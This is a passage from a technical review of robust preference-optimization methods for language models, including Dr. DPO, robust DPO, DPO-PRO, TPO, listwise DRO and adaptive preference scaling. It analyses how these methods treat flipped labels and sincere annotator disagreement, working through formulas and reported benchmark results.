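The weights suit the paper's purpose, which is to reduce the effect of swapped labels, but describing them as a worst case is wrong. Dr. DPO is an optimistic method of the kind that Blanchet and colleagues assign to robust statistics. The paper also proves an upper bound on the log-likelihood for nearby distributions, but this is a lower bound on the loss, so it gives no protection against a distribution shift. Rakhmasari and colleagues repeated the worst-case description in 2026, whereas *PORT* lists Dr.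 DPO among the methods for noisy labels.

At the default β′ = 1, Dr. DPO pushes the model towards giving the minority's choice a probability of zero. With this setting, it maximises the average of exp(−ℓ), which is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, not the average log-probability. If 80% of annotators choose A and the model gives A a probability p, the average is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1. The margin therefore grows without limit, and would do so even with a majority of 51%. Above β′ = 1, the best margin for the 80% majority is log 4 / (1 − 1/β′), which is 2.77 at β′ = 2 and approaches DPO's 1.39 as β′ grows. These results assume large batches. With a batch size of one, Dr. DPO is identical to DPO.

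*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) argues, conversely, that Dr. DPO is not robust enough because an extreme flipped label keeps its influence. However, its proof calculates the weights relative to the flipped labels alone, so a single flipped label always has a weight of 1. The loss above averages over the whole batch, so the weight of one extreme label shrinks to zero.

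### Results with and without flipped labels

Wu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of noise. Pointwise noise means poor responses, such as a film review full of meaningless chatter, which make the reference model worse if developers fine-tune on them. Pairwise noise means pairs in which the worse response is labelled as preferred. They argue that DPO can handle pointwise noise if β is small. In their test on film reviews with only low-quality data, a β of 0.01 did better than 0.1. A simple explanation is that a small β lets the policy move further from a bad reference model. Lowering β did not repair the damage from swapped labels, so they developed Dr. DPO. Sincere disagreement fits neither category, because pairwise noise assumes that one response is really better.

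The main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF after randomly flipping some of the training labels. Accuracy is the percentage of test pairs on which the model gave the preferred response the higher implied reward. The win rate is how often GPT-4 chose the model's answer over the dataset's preferred response.

| Method | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 20% flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
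|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 61.3 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| Robust DPO with a flip rate | 64.4 | 62.5 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO did best throughout, but its win rate was five points higher with 40% of the labels flipped than with none. Flipping labels should not improve the answers, so the win rates are probably noisy or partly measure something other than learned preferences.

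The team attributes Dr. DPO's advantage without added label flips to mistakes already in HH-RLHF, but disagreement among annotators could explain it equally well. Even if every minority choice is sincere, a model that fits those choices less closely may predict the majority's choices more reliably, and so score higher on test labels from the same population.

In an independent comparison, *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) found much less benefit from Dr. DPO. With a reward model as the judge, Dr. DPO's average win rate against ordinary DPO was 50.3% across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, which is no real improvement. On one benchmark of 80 prompts, Dr. DPO trained with 30% of labels flipped won only 34% of comparisons against DPO trained on the original labels. Cho, Ahn and Yun were promoting a rival method, and they used one fixed setting for each objective, so better tuning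 might have helped Dr. DPO.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do not try to find the wrong labels. They assume that every label has the same probability ε of being swapped, below one half, and correct the loss for the average effect. Writing ℓ(m) for −log σ(m), the loss of robust DPO is

[(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

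A swapped label exchanges m and −m. Averaging the loss over correct labels (probability 1 − ε) and swapped labels (probability ε) cancels the ℓ(−m) terms and leaves ℓ(m), the loss on the clean label.

Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the corrected loss simplifies to ℓ(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε). The correction therefore adds the same amount to the influence of every comparison, which is 0.125 at ε = 0.1. A badly fitted comparison still has the most influence, but its share of the total is smaller.

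In the 80/20 conflict, an assumed flip rate of 10% implies that the true split is 87.5/12.5, and the margin rises from 1.39 to log 7 ≈ 1.95. If the assumed rate is 20%, the correction treats every minority vote as a slip, and the margin has no limit. The recorded votes fit flip rates of 0%, 10% and 20% equally well. The theory requires a known flip rate. The paper suggests choosing it by cross-validation in practice, but the held-out labels contain the same mixture of mistakes and minority choices.

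Label smoothing, an older method also called conservative DPO, adds the two terms and does not divide by 1 − 2ε. It makes the model less confident instead of more, and at ε = 0.1 it lowers the margin in the 80/20 conflict to 1.05. The two methods therefore treat the minority in opposite ways, even though both assume the same random labelling errors.

For log-linear policies, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO with clean labels, where ε is the rate at which labels are flipped. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times at 40%.

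In their main test, they trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively, with 40% of the training labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data, while DPO on the flipped data reached 0.88. This test matched robust DPO's assumptions exactly, because the flips were random and the experimenters knew the rate. Results on ordinary preference data are mixed. Chowdhury and colleagues report that robust DPO, with an assumed flip rate of 10%, did better than DPO on dialogue. When Cao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on other data, robust DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 37.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an AI judge, compared with 40.8% for DPO.

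### Treating misfits as outliers

A third approach assumes that a few labels are badly wrong and that the rest follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate correction δ to each comparison's margin and penalises the correction by λ times its size. If the model fits a comparison well, δ is zero. If the misfit is large, a nonzero δ increases the loss less than changing the reward would. This caps each comparison's influence at λ. The paper lists personal bias among the causes of corruption, so it counts some sincere views as errors.

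Its main theorem does not support the corrections. It sets λ = 1/n in a loss averaged over n comparisons, and at that value the penalty always exceeds the improvement in fit, so every δ is zero and the method is the same as ordinary training. The theorem shows that a few bounded errors do limited harm, which is also true without the corrections. The experiments are more informative, as the method outperformed standard training on simulated robots with three kinds of artificial error, and DPO on dialogue and summaries judged by Claude 3.

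*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) goes further and discards the worst-fitting comparisons. The developer specifies the share ε of comparisons that may be corrupt, and the method fits the reward to the 1 − ε share it can fit best.

The table shows these methods applied to the batch of four losses and to the 80/20 conflict. Influence is the weight multiplied by the slope of the loss. DRO uses a temperature of 1, the flip rate is 10%, the cap is 0.5, Dr. DPO uses β′ = 1, and trimming removes a quarter of the data.

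| Method | Hardest comparison's share of influence | Margin in the 80/20 conflict | Assumption about the 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DRO | 81% | 0.69 | Their share may be larger in future |
| Ordinary DPO | 56% | 1.39 | They count in proportion to their number |
| Robust DPO | 48% | 1.95 | Some are random slips |
| Capped influence | 45% | 1.95 | Some are arbitrary errors |
| Dr. DPO | 28% | No limit | Labels that fit badly are less reliable |
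| Trimming | 0% | No limit | All may be corrupt |

### Data that could tell a mistake from a view

No choice of loss can settle which assumption is right, but other data can help.

Asking the same person again is the most direct way to tell a slip from a sincere minority view. Suppose slips affect 10% of labels, and someone picks B where most people pick A. They will pick B again 10% of the time if the first choice was a slip, and 90% of the time if it was sincere. A second vote for B therefore multiplies the odds that the view is sincere by nine. Repeating the question does not detect consistent errors, such as a misread instruction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends checking during annotation whether people answer consistently and whether rewording a question changes their answer. It warns that excluding everyone who fails may discard valid data.

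Having several annotators judge each pair shows which pairs are contested. If everyone prefers A but annotators mislabel 10% of pairs by accident, five annotators will split 3–2 in favour of A on about 7% of pairs. If 30% of people sincerely prefer B and nobody mislabels, that split will occur on about 31%. *CleanRM* (2026) points out that disagreement varies with the pair. People clearly reject a response that violates an explicit instruction but disagree over whether practical help or empathy is better, so a single flip rate is wrong for both. Its remedy uses a small set of clean labels, but in the choice between help and empathy, whoever provides the clean label decides which view counts as correct.

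Annotator identities make it possible to test whether dissent follows a pattern. Random slips are unpredictable, but a person's earlier choices, or those of similar people, may predict a sincere minority view. Chakraborty and colleagues used identities in this way to infer groups with different rewards. Cao and colleagues use them, with the same expectation-maximisation algorithm, to estimate how reliable each person is. Their method, RE-PO, assumes that every pair has one noise-free preference. If the model gives a recorded choice probability p and the annotator has reliability η, the probability that the label is correct is

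w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].

Each update sets the annotator's reliability to the average w across their labels. Suppose the model gives each of a dissenter's choices a probability of 0.2, and their reliability starts at 0.9. If the model stays the same, their reliability falls to 0.69, 0.36, 0.12 and then 0.03 over four updates. Once w is below one half, training mostly pushes the model towards the opposite of what the person chose. A real dissenter would agree with the majority on many pairs, so the fall would be smaller, but dissenting consistently would not prevent it. Knowing who gave each label helps a minority only if the method allows more than one right answer.

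Stated confidence is useful mainly for finding weak preferences. A person who reports being unsure probably doesn't mind much which response wins. A confident dissenter may hold a minority view or may have misunderstood the task.

The type of task can also help distinguish wrong labels from minority views. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and as signal when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Many preference datasets mix tasks that require this with tasks that don't, so developers would have to sort the prompts before choosing a method.

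### Tests on real disagreement

Several recent studies have trained noise-robust methods on labels from people who really disagreed. They mostly used MultiPref, a dataset that identifies its 227 annotators and has several judgements for each pair. RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1%, and that of Mistral-7B from 28.8% to 31.8%. It assigned high reliability to most annotators and low reliability to a sizeable minority. In separate tests on AI-labelled data, Cao and colleagues give examples of low-confidence labels that favoured off-topic answers, so the method finds some real mistakes. They do not report whether the MultiPref annotators with low reliability scores were careless or had different views.

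Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, also estimate reliability, but they allow for ties and for the errors each annotator tends to make. They train on the most probable true label and give less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. With DPO on Llama-3-8B, this raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Filtering out the labels with the lowest stated confidence instead raised it to 45.2%.

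The improvement came partly from discarding contested pairs. Simple voting classed 12% of MultiPref pairs as ties, while the new method classed 29% that way and removed them. A model trained this way learns little about the questions that divide people. The reliability scores are also uncertain. The annotators with the lowest scores had labelled very few pairs, and the second dataset, HelpSteer2, did not identify annotators, so the team used each label's position in the record instead.

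Cho and colleagues test a method that uses the model's margin to divide each comparison's weight among three possibilities: a correct label, a flipped label and a tie. On MultiPref, the average weight for a tie was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they diverged and 0.100 when most called the pair a tie. These averages are in the right order but differ only slightly, so the margin is a weak indicator of whether people disagree. The method also has no category for pairs on which annotators sincerely and strongly prefer different responses.

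In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately suppress minority preferences when training image generators. They class both mistakes and "subjective divergences" as minority labels. They showed 25 people a pair of images in which the dataset's label favoured the right-hand one. Eighteen preferred the left-hand image and seven agreed with the label. The paper describes such minority preferences as valid, but its method reduces the weight of any label that the model contradicts or predicts unstably. Its controlled tests simulate minority labels by flipping labels at random, although the paper acknowledges that real minority labels are not random.

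These studies judge success by general quality, usually with an AI judge, and none reports results for separate groups of annotators. The formulas imply that a consistent minority will lose influence, but the experiments have not measured how much. MultiPref identifies its annotators, so researchers could test this directly. They could hold out some choices by annotators whose labels a method gives less weight, and check whether a model trained with the noise-robust method predicts those choices less accurately than one trained with ordinary DPO.

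## Guarding against a different label on each comparison

When a robust method reweights comparisons, one badly fitted pair can dominate a batch. A narrower ambiguity set keeps every comparison's ordinary weight, prompt and responses fixed and lets only the label vary. The worst case can then include reversed labels, as if some annotators had voted the other way, but it can't give any pair extra weight.

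### Why only the label

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that the label is the main source of uncertainty. Developers choose the prompts and sample the responses from a model they know, and collecting more data reduces any remaining uncertainty about both. More data doesn't resolve uncertainty about the labels, because AI judges and reward models make errors, and people are subjective, inconsistent and liable to change their minds. Confining the ambiguity set to labels also makes training less cautious than if the set covered prompts and responses too.

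This argument applies better to the training data than to deployment, because developers do not choose what users ask. A method that varies only the label does not directly protect against new kinds of prompt.

The team's method, DPO-PRO, needs an estimate q of the probability that the first response is preferred. Developers can get one by averaging several people's votes, querying an AI judge repeatedly, or converting a reward model's scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. The ambiguity set contains every probability p that satisfies

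(p − q)² / [q(1 − q)] ≤ ρ.

The left-hand side is the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions of votes. The expected loss is linear in p, so the worst p is always at one end of the permitted interval. If the model currently favours the first response, the worst case is

p = q − √(ρ · q(1 − q)).

If the model favours the second response, the minus becomes a plus. Either way, p stays between 0 and 1. Since √(q(1 − q)) is the standard deviation of a single vote, a radius of 0.1 permits a shift as large as the standard error of an average of ten votes.

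Reversing a label adds the margin m to its loss, so the robust loss is the ordinary loss plus the size of the shift times |m|. Kim and colleagues interpret the extra term as a penalty on being confident when the votes are split. For the 70/30 split and a radius of 0.1, the shift is 0.145, so the worst case is 55.5/44.5 and the best margin falls from 0.85 to 0.22. For splits closer to even than about 65/35, the worst case can reach an even split, so the best margin is zero.

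The algorithm adds almost no computation to training. It calculates p for each comparison, holds it fixed, and takes an ordinary gradient step. Unlike the reweighting methods, it does not have to compare losses across a batch to find the worst case.

When a comparison has a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, so the permitted shift is zero and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. Most preference datasets have labels of this kind. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with 1 − ε and 0 with ε for some small ε, but the permitted shift is then the same for every comparison.

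### DPO-PRO with noisy preferences

The main experiment trained Phi-3-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, on about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A reward model supplied the preference probabilities. Adding noise at rate α changed each probability q to (1 − α)q + α(1 − q). The table shows how often the trained model's answer beat the dataset's preferred response, according to a reward model and GPT-4o-mini.

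| Method | Reward model, no noise | Reward model, 30% noise | Reward model, 60% noise | GPT-4o-mini, no noise | GPT-4o-mini, 30% noise | GPT-4o-mini, 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
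| DPO-PRO, radius 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

On the reward-model measures, DPO and Dr. DPO both beat all three versions of DPO-PRO at 30% noise, although Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO beats the baselines at every noise level. The Dr. DPO results are hard to interpret because the formula given for that baseline has the opposite sign from the real Dr. DPO loss, so it gives badly fitted comparisons more weight. If the code follows the formula, the results labelled Dr. DPO are for standard DRO.

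DPO-PRO has the best results at 60% noise, but at that level the data favour the worse response on every pair with a clear preference. A response that the reward model prefers with certainty gets a training probability of only 40%. All the training probabilities lie between 40% and 60%, and with a radius of 0.1 the best margin in that range is zero. The version with the highest reward-model win rate therefore has an objective that is best met by learning nothing from the labels. Ignoring misleading data is sensible, but stopping before preference training would have the same effect, and the paper does not report how the model scored at that point.

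The second experiment used data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health messages to mothers by phone. Its health workers can also make a limited number of live calls each week. A language model turned instructions such as "prioritise young and low-income mothers" into formulas for choosing who gets a live call, and a simulation of 2,100 mothers showed whom each formula favoured. GPT-4o-mini compared each of 9,500 pairs of formulas ten times, and these comparisons supplied q.

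When 30% noise was added to the training data, DPO's win rate against formulas from that data fell from 55.0% to 45.0%, while DPO-PRO's rose from 35.3% to 63.9%. Noise should not improve a model, so these win rates probably vary a lot from run to run. Kim and colleagues also give examples in which DPO-PRO interpreted instructions more narrowly than DPO. Asked to prioritise midday calls, DPO-PRO chose only the slot from 12:30, while DPO also included the one from 10:30.

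### A finite target for single labels

*TPO* includes a label penalty that works with one vote per pair. It assumes that each recorded label could be reversed with a probability of up to r. Reversing it raises the loss by m, which hurts only if the margin is positive, so the robust loss is

ℓ(m) + r · max(m, 0).

For a positive margin, the slope of this loss is r − σ(−m). It is zero at

m = log((1 − r) / r),

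which is 4.60 at r = 0.01, 2.94 at r = 0.05 and 1.39 at r = 0.2. From r = 0.5 upwards the best margin is zero. Plain DPO has no such target, because the loss on a single label keeps falling as the margin grows. A finite target does not necessarily keep the policy close to the reference model, though. At β = 0.1, a margin of 2.94 still means raising the preferred response relative to the rejected one by a factor of about six trillion.

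For positive margins, the formula is the same as label smoothing. When the model's ranking contradicts the label, smoothing reduces the label's influence, while TPO leaves it at full strength.

In the 80/20 conflict, the worst case reverses some of the majority's votes but none of the minority's, because reversing a minority vote would lower the loss. If a share a of annotators prefers A, the best margin satisfies σ(d) = a(1 − r), as long as a(1 − r) is at least one half. At r = 0.05 this gives σ(d) = 0.76, which lowers the margin in favour of A from 1.39 to 1.15. In the batch of four comparisons, the hardest one's share of the total influence rises from 56% to 63%. The label penalty therefore works in the same direction as standard DRO, but less strongly.

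### Three radii in one objective

TPO combines this loss with two other protections, each with its own radius. For each comparison, the first slightly changes the embeddings of the prompt's words in the direction that most increases the loss, and leaves the response embeddings alone. It applies the same change when calculating the probabilities of both responses under the policy and the reference model. In the main experiments, it makes this change in one step.

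As a second protection, TPO weights the groups but keeps the weights within a total-variation radius of the groups' shares of the data. Group-robust DPO, by contrast, can move all the weight to one group.

The three protections can be combined because the worst case for each can be found separately. The method first finds the worst label distribution for each comparison, which gives the formula above, then the worst prompt perturbation under that loss, and finally the worst group weights. It then updates the policy to reduce the weighted loss. Setting the radius for any protection to zero turns that protection off.

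For log-linear policies, *TPO* proves that the error in the learned parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4). This is the same rate as for WDPO, but n is now the size of the smallest group, no matter how much data the other groups supply.

### Tests on text clusters and simulated rewards

The main benchmark's groups are six clusters of similar texts found by an algorithm, and its preferences come from simulated rewards, so it contains no disagreement between people. The prompts are the opening words of short social-media posts. A model completed each prompt eight times, and a classifier scored the completions for anger and fear. The completion with the highest combined score became the preferred response, and the one with the lowest became the rejected one.

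In training, anger counted for 20% of the score and fear for 80%. The preference shift reversed these weights. The group shift made the clusters' shares equal, where they had ranged from 3% to 40%. The prompt shift replaced at most one word with a synonym. A combined test applied all three shifts. The table shows accuracy on the worst cluster, averaged over three runs.

| Model and method | No shift | Groups | Prompts | Preferences | Combined |
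|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DPO | 77.8 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Dr. DPO | 81.4 | 77.1 | 76.8 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, WDPO | 84.1 | 78.9 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TPO | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 79.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, DPO | 86.2 | 83.4 | 85.4 | 81.4 | 82.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. DPO | 81.0 | 79.9 | 81.0 | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WDPO | 84.2 | 80.9 | 85.8 | 79.7 | 81.2 |
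| Llama-3.2-1B, TPO | 87.6 | 83.5 | 86.7 | 81.3 | 83.2 |

The team also ranked seven methods, including three partial versions of TPO, on average and worst-cluster accuracy in all five tests. Among the complete methods on the Qwen model, TPO had the best average rank (1.10), followed by WDPO (3.20), DPO (5.30) and Dr. DPO (6.50). On the Llama model, plain DPO (4.15) ranked ahead of WDPO (5.80) and Dr. DPO (7.00). Whether an earlier robust method improves on DPO evidently depends on the model.

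TPO's own advantage varies almost as much. Averaged over the four shifts, it raised worst-cluster accuracy by 4.7 points on the small Qwen model but by only 0.45 on the small Llama model. DPO's standard deviation between runs reaches 2.4 points on the Llama model, so the Llama gain could easily be chance. The gains on three-billion-parameter versions of the two models were 3.3 and 4.7 points. But DPO did worse on both of these larger models than on the smaller ones, so the DPO settings may not have suited the larger models.

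Much of the benefit does not seem to come from preparing for a shift. On the small Qwen model, TPO's largest gain in worst-cluster accuracy, 7.3 points, came in the test with no shift. Reversing the reward weights was also a mild test, since it lowered DPO's average accuracy by only four points on Qwen and two on Llama, so the anger and fear scores must often have favoured the same response.

Results for the partial versions also cast doubt on whether each protection guards against its own kind of shift. If each did, the label penalty should have helped most when the preferences changed. In that test on the Qwen model, it reached 80.0% on the worst cluster, while prompt perturbation alone reached 83.0%, slightly above full TPO. Prompt perturbation also beat group weighting when the group shares changed, by 80.4% to 76.8%. Prompt perturbation may simply be effective at reducing overfitting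 on this task.

In a separate data-poisoning test, the team reversed between 10% and 40% of the training labels and used only TPO's label penalty. When the reversals were random, the flip-rate correction did best, as expected from its assumptions. TPO generally beat DPO and was competitive with Dr. DPO. When the attack targeted the pairs with the clearest preferences, Dr. DPO did well at low reversal rates, but TPO did best at higher ones. The team suggests that the penalty prevents overconfidence, which is plausible because it can limit how confidently the model learns a reversed label. However, it does not reduce that label's influence on training while the model still favours the other response.

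The last test used Llama models trained on UltraFeedback prompts, with preferences from ArmoRM. Their scores come from the six tasks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which test general ability. For the one-billion-parameter model, the average scores were 28.0 for WDPO, 28.3 for DPO, 28.8 for TPO and 29.0 for Dr. DPO. TPO's clearest gains were in following precise instructions, where the eight-billion-parameter model scored 75.4 with DPO, 77.6 with TPO without the label penalty, and 79.6 with TPO at r = 0.005. Most other scores changed by about a point or less.

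### Rankings of several responses

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026; not the Dr. DPO team) extends the label penalty to datasets that rank several responses to each prompt. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, which fills the places in a ranking one at a time. The probability that a response takes first place is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the responses' scores. The same rule then fills second place from the remaining responses, and so on. The loss is minus the logarithm of the whole ranking's probability, and for two responses it is the DPO loss.

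The ambiguity set allows the recorded ranking to be wrong with a probability of up to r, so the robust loss is

(1 − r) · (loss on the recorded ranking) + r · (loss on the worst ranking).

The worst ranking lists the responses from the lowest score to the highest, so sorting them finds it without checking every possible order (more than 3.6 million for ten responses). If a ranking places a higher-scoring response immediately before a lower-scoring one, swapping them increases the loss. The swap changes only the sum for the second of the two places, which becomes larger because it now includes the higher-scoring response instead of the lower-scoring one. Repeating such swaps raises the loss until the scores are in ascending order.

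For example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.72 for the order the model favours and 3.72 for its reverse. At r = 0.05, the robust loss on the favoured order is 0.87. With two responses, the formula reduces to the label penalty in TPO.

Each list's worst case does not depend on the rest of the batch, which makes the theory simpler than for methods that reweight a batch. For log-linear policies, Wu and colleagues prove that halving the error in the objective takes about four times as many lists, whereas the guarantee for Mandal and colleagues' robust DPO requires about 16 times as many comparisons.

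The experiments used UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, and corrupted the training rankings in two ways. "Near-tie" noise swapped the two neighbouring responses with the closest scores, and "top-rank" noise moved a worse response to first place. The table shows how well Qwen3-8B reproduced clean rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

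| Corrupted rankings in training | DPO | DPO with total-variation weights | KLDPO | Listwise | Robust listwise, r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.338 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| 40%, near-tie | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.318 | 0.348 | 0.356 |
| All, near-tie | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| 40%, top-rank | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| All, top-rank | 0.039 | −0.056 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

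The robust version did slightly worse than the ordinary listwise loss on clean rankings and slightly better on all the noisy ones, and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B showed the same pattern. Most of these differences are too small to trust, because Wu and colleagues' two results for Qwen3-0.6B on clean rankings at a radius of 0.1 differ by 0.023, more than almost every gain in the table. The improvement was larger, and appeared on both models, when every ranking had the wrong response on top. In that setting, the two methods that give hard comparisons more weight did worse than plain DPO, as expected when the hard comparisons are the wrong ones.

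The robust version's performance depends on the radius. At a radius of 0.1, it did worse than the ordinary listwise loss in all five settings on Qwen3-8B. At 0.5, the smaller model's agreement with clean rankings fell to 0.126, less than half its ordinary level.

Wu and colleagues also trained models on their own responses, ranked by a reward model during training. GPT-4 preferred the 8B model's answer to the dataset's preferred response in 25.0% of cases after training on pairs and in 23.8% after training on lists of four. With a radius of 0.05, these figures rose to 27.7% and 28.9%. For the 0.6B model, a radius of 0.02 worked better, raising the rate from 7.8% to 10.2% for pairs and from 5.9% to 10.5% for lists. With these radii, training on pairs worked nearly as well as training on lists.

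### One radius for agreed and contested questions

TPO and the listwise method treat every label within a group as equally uncertain. Suppose 98% of people agree on one question and only 60% on another, and the dataset records one vote on each. If both votes match the majority, the right margins are 3.89 and 0.41. A compromise radius of 0.2 sets the target at 1.39 for both, which is too low for the first question and too high for the second.

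Collecting more votes only partly solves this, because the radius then adds to the disagreement already in the data. With all the votes on the 60/40 question, ordinary DPO would find the right margin of 0.41. At a radius of 0.2, the worst case reverses a fifth of the majority's votes, leaving 48% for the majority's choice, so the best margin is zero.

*TPO* allows each group its own label radius, so a developer could choose a larger radius for a contested topic. This would help only if the groups separated contested questions from agreed ones, and clusters of similar texts may not do so. In the listwise method, a complete reversal of the ranking counts as no less plausible than a swap between two nearly equal responses. Wu and colleagues leave data-adaptive radii for future work.

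DPO-PRO comes closest to a solution because the same radius affects different comparisons differently. A radius of 0.1 can move a 70/30 split by 14 points, a 95/5 split by seven, and a unanimous vote by none. But DPO-PRO relies on a good estimate of q. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time. DPO-PRO then treats the preference as unanimous and sets no limit on the margin. Taking q from a reward model is also risky. *Diverging Preferences* found that standard reward models score contested pairs about as decisively as agreed ones, so the protection would be weakest where people disagree most.

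Developers who know how annotators split on each pair could set TPO's radius for that pair to the share who disagreed with the majority. For a 70/30 split, a radius of 0.3 gives a target of log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85, which is the ordinary DPO margin. Whenever the margin favours the majority, the whole loss is the same as that of ordinary DPO trained on all the votes. A radius that matched the disagreement exactly would therefore add no information beyond the votes.

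## How adaptive preference scaling works

A single label radius sets the same target margin whether people agree on a question or are divided over it. Adaptive preference scaling tries to let the reward difference grow large where a preference is clear and keep it small where the preference is doubtful. It needs only one label per comparison.

The size of a reward difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) describes a choice between a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky one that usually goes well but is occasionally catastrophic. The risky action could be justified if the good result is strongly preferred to the mediocre one, but if the preference is slight, the safe action might be better.

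In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between responses A and B equals the log-odds that people prefer A, so it is 0.41 when 60% of people prefer A and 2.94 when 95% do. Hong and colleagues argue that using this relation for every pair restricts the range of rewards available for training the policy. The relation may also be wrong for nearly equal responses, where a slight change in one could shift people's preferences sharply. Their loss lets the relation vary from pair to pair.

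### A worst case on one comparison

Hong and colleagues adapted a robust objective that Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) studied in *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size*. The adaptation replaces the original's single KL limit on the weights of the whole training set with a separate limit on each comparison.

For a comparison with margin m, the worst case divides a total weight of one between two outcomes. The first costs −m, which is a gain if the model ranks the pair correctly and a loss if it doesn't. The second costs nothing. If the first outcome has weight p, the loss is

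maximum over p of −p · m − τ₀ · KL(p, ½), subject to KL(p, ½) ≤ ρ₀.

KL(p, ½) is the divergence of the weights p and 1 − p from an even split. The radius ρ₀ and the small positive number τ₀ are the same for every comparison. Limiting the divergence to ρ₀ keeps p within an interval around ½. At ρ₀ = 0.193, for example, p can lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8.

The weight p is not the probability that the label is wrong, because reversing the label would change the loss from −m to m, whereas the second outcome has a loss of zero. If the second outcome had a loss of m, the worst case would be the same for margins of m and −m, and the model could not learn which response people prefer.

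### The multiplier becomes the scale

The standard way to remove a constraint is to charge for breaking it. With a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, the problem becomes

minimum over λ ≥ 0 of the maximum over p of −p · m − τ₀ · KL(p, ½) − λ · [KL(p, ½) − ρ₀].

Writing τ for λ + τ₀ combines the two KL terms into one, −τ · KL(p, ½). Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero then gives p = σ(−m/τ). Substituting this back gives

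−τ log σ(m/τ) − τ log 2 + (τ − τ₀) · ρ₀.

The term −τ₀ρ₀ is a constant and makes no difference to training. With ρ = ρ₀ − log 2, what remains is the adaptive preference loss:

ℓ(m, τ) = −τ log σ(m/τ) + ρτ.

The multiplier is now the scale τ, which divides the margin. At τ = 1, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy plus a constant. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters and a separate τ for each comparison to minimise the average of ℓ. Each τ must lie between τ₀ and an upper bound τ_max. Policy training then uses only the reward model, without the scales.

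The radius only has an effect below log 2, or about 0.693. The weights can't be further than that from an even split, so a larger radius doesn't constrain them and τ stays at τ₀. The useful values of ρ therefore lie between −0.693 and 0.

Clear preferences get a larger τ, which is the opposite of how temperature works in classifier calibration. Hong and colleagues explain that a classifier's temperature is higher for uncertain cases because dividing a fixed score by a larger number makes the prediction less confident. In adaptive preference scaling, the reward difference is not fixed, and a larger τ allows it to grow.

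### The scale for a split vote

Suppose a share p of annotators prefers A. For any given τ, the best reward difference is

d = τ · log[p / (1 − p)].

Substituting this into the expected loss gives τ · [H(p) + ρ], where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the binary entropy of the vote. Entropy measures how evenly the vote is split, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 0.693 for an even one. The expression is linear in τ, so the best τ is always at one of the bounds. It is τ₀ if the entropy is above −ρ, and τ_max if it is below.

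The table shows the result for ρ = −0.5 and scales between 0.1 and 5.

| Share preferring A | Entropy | Best τ | Reward difference, adaptive loss | Reward difference, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
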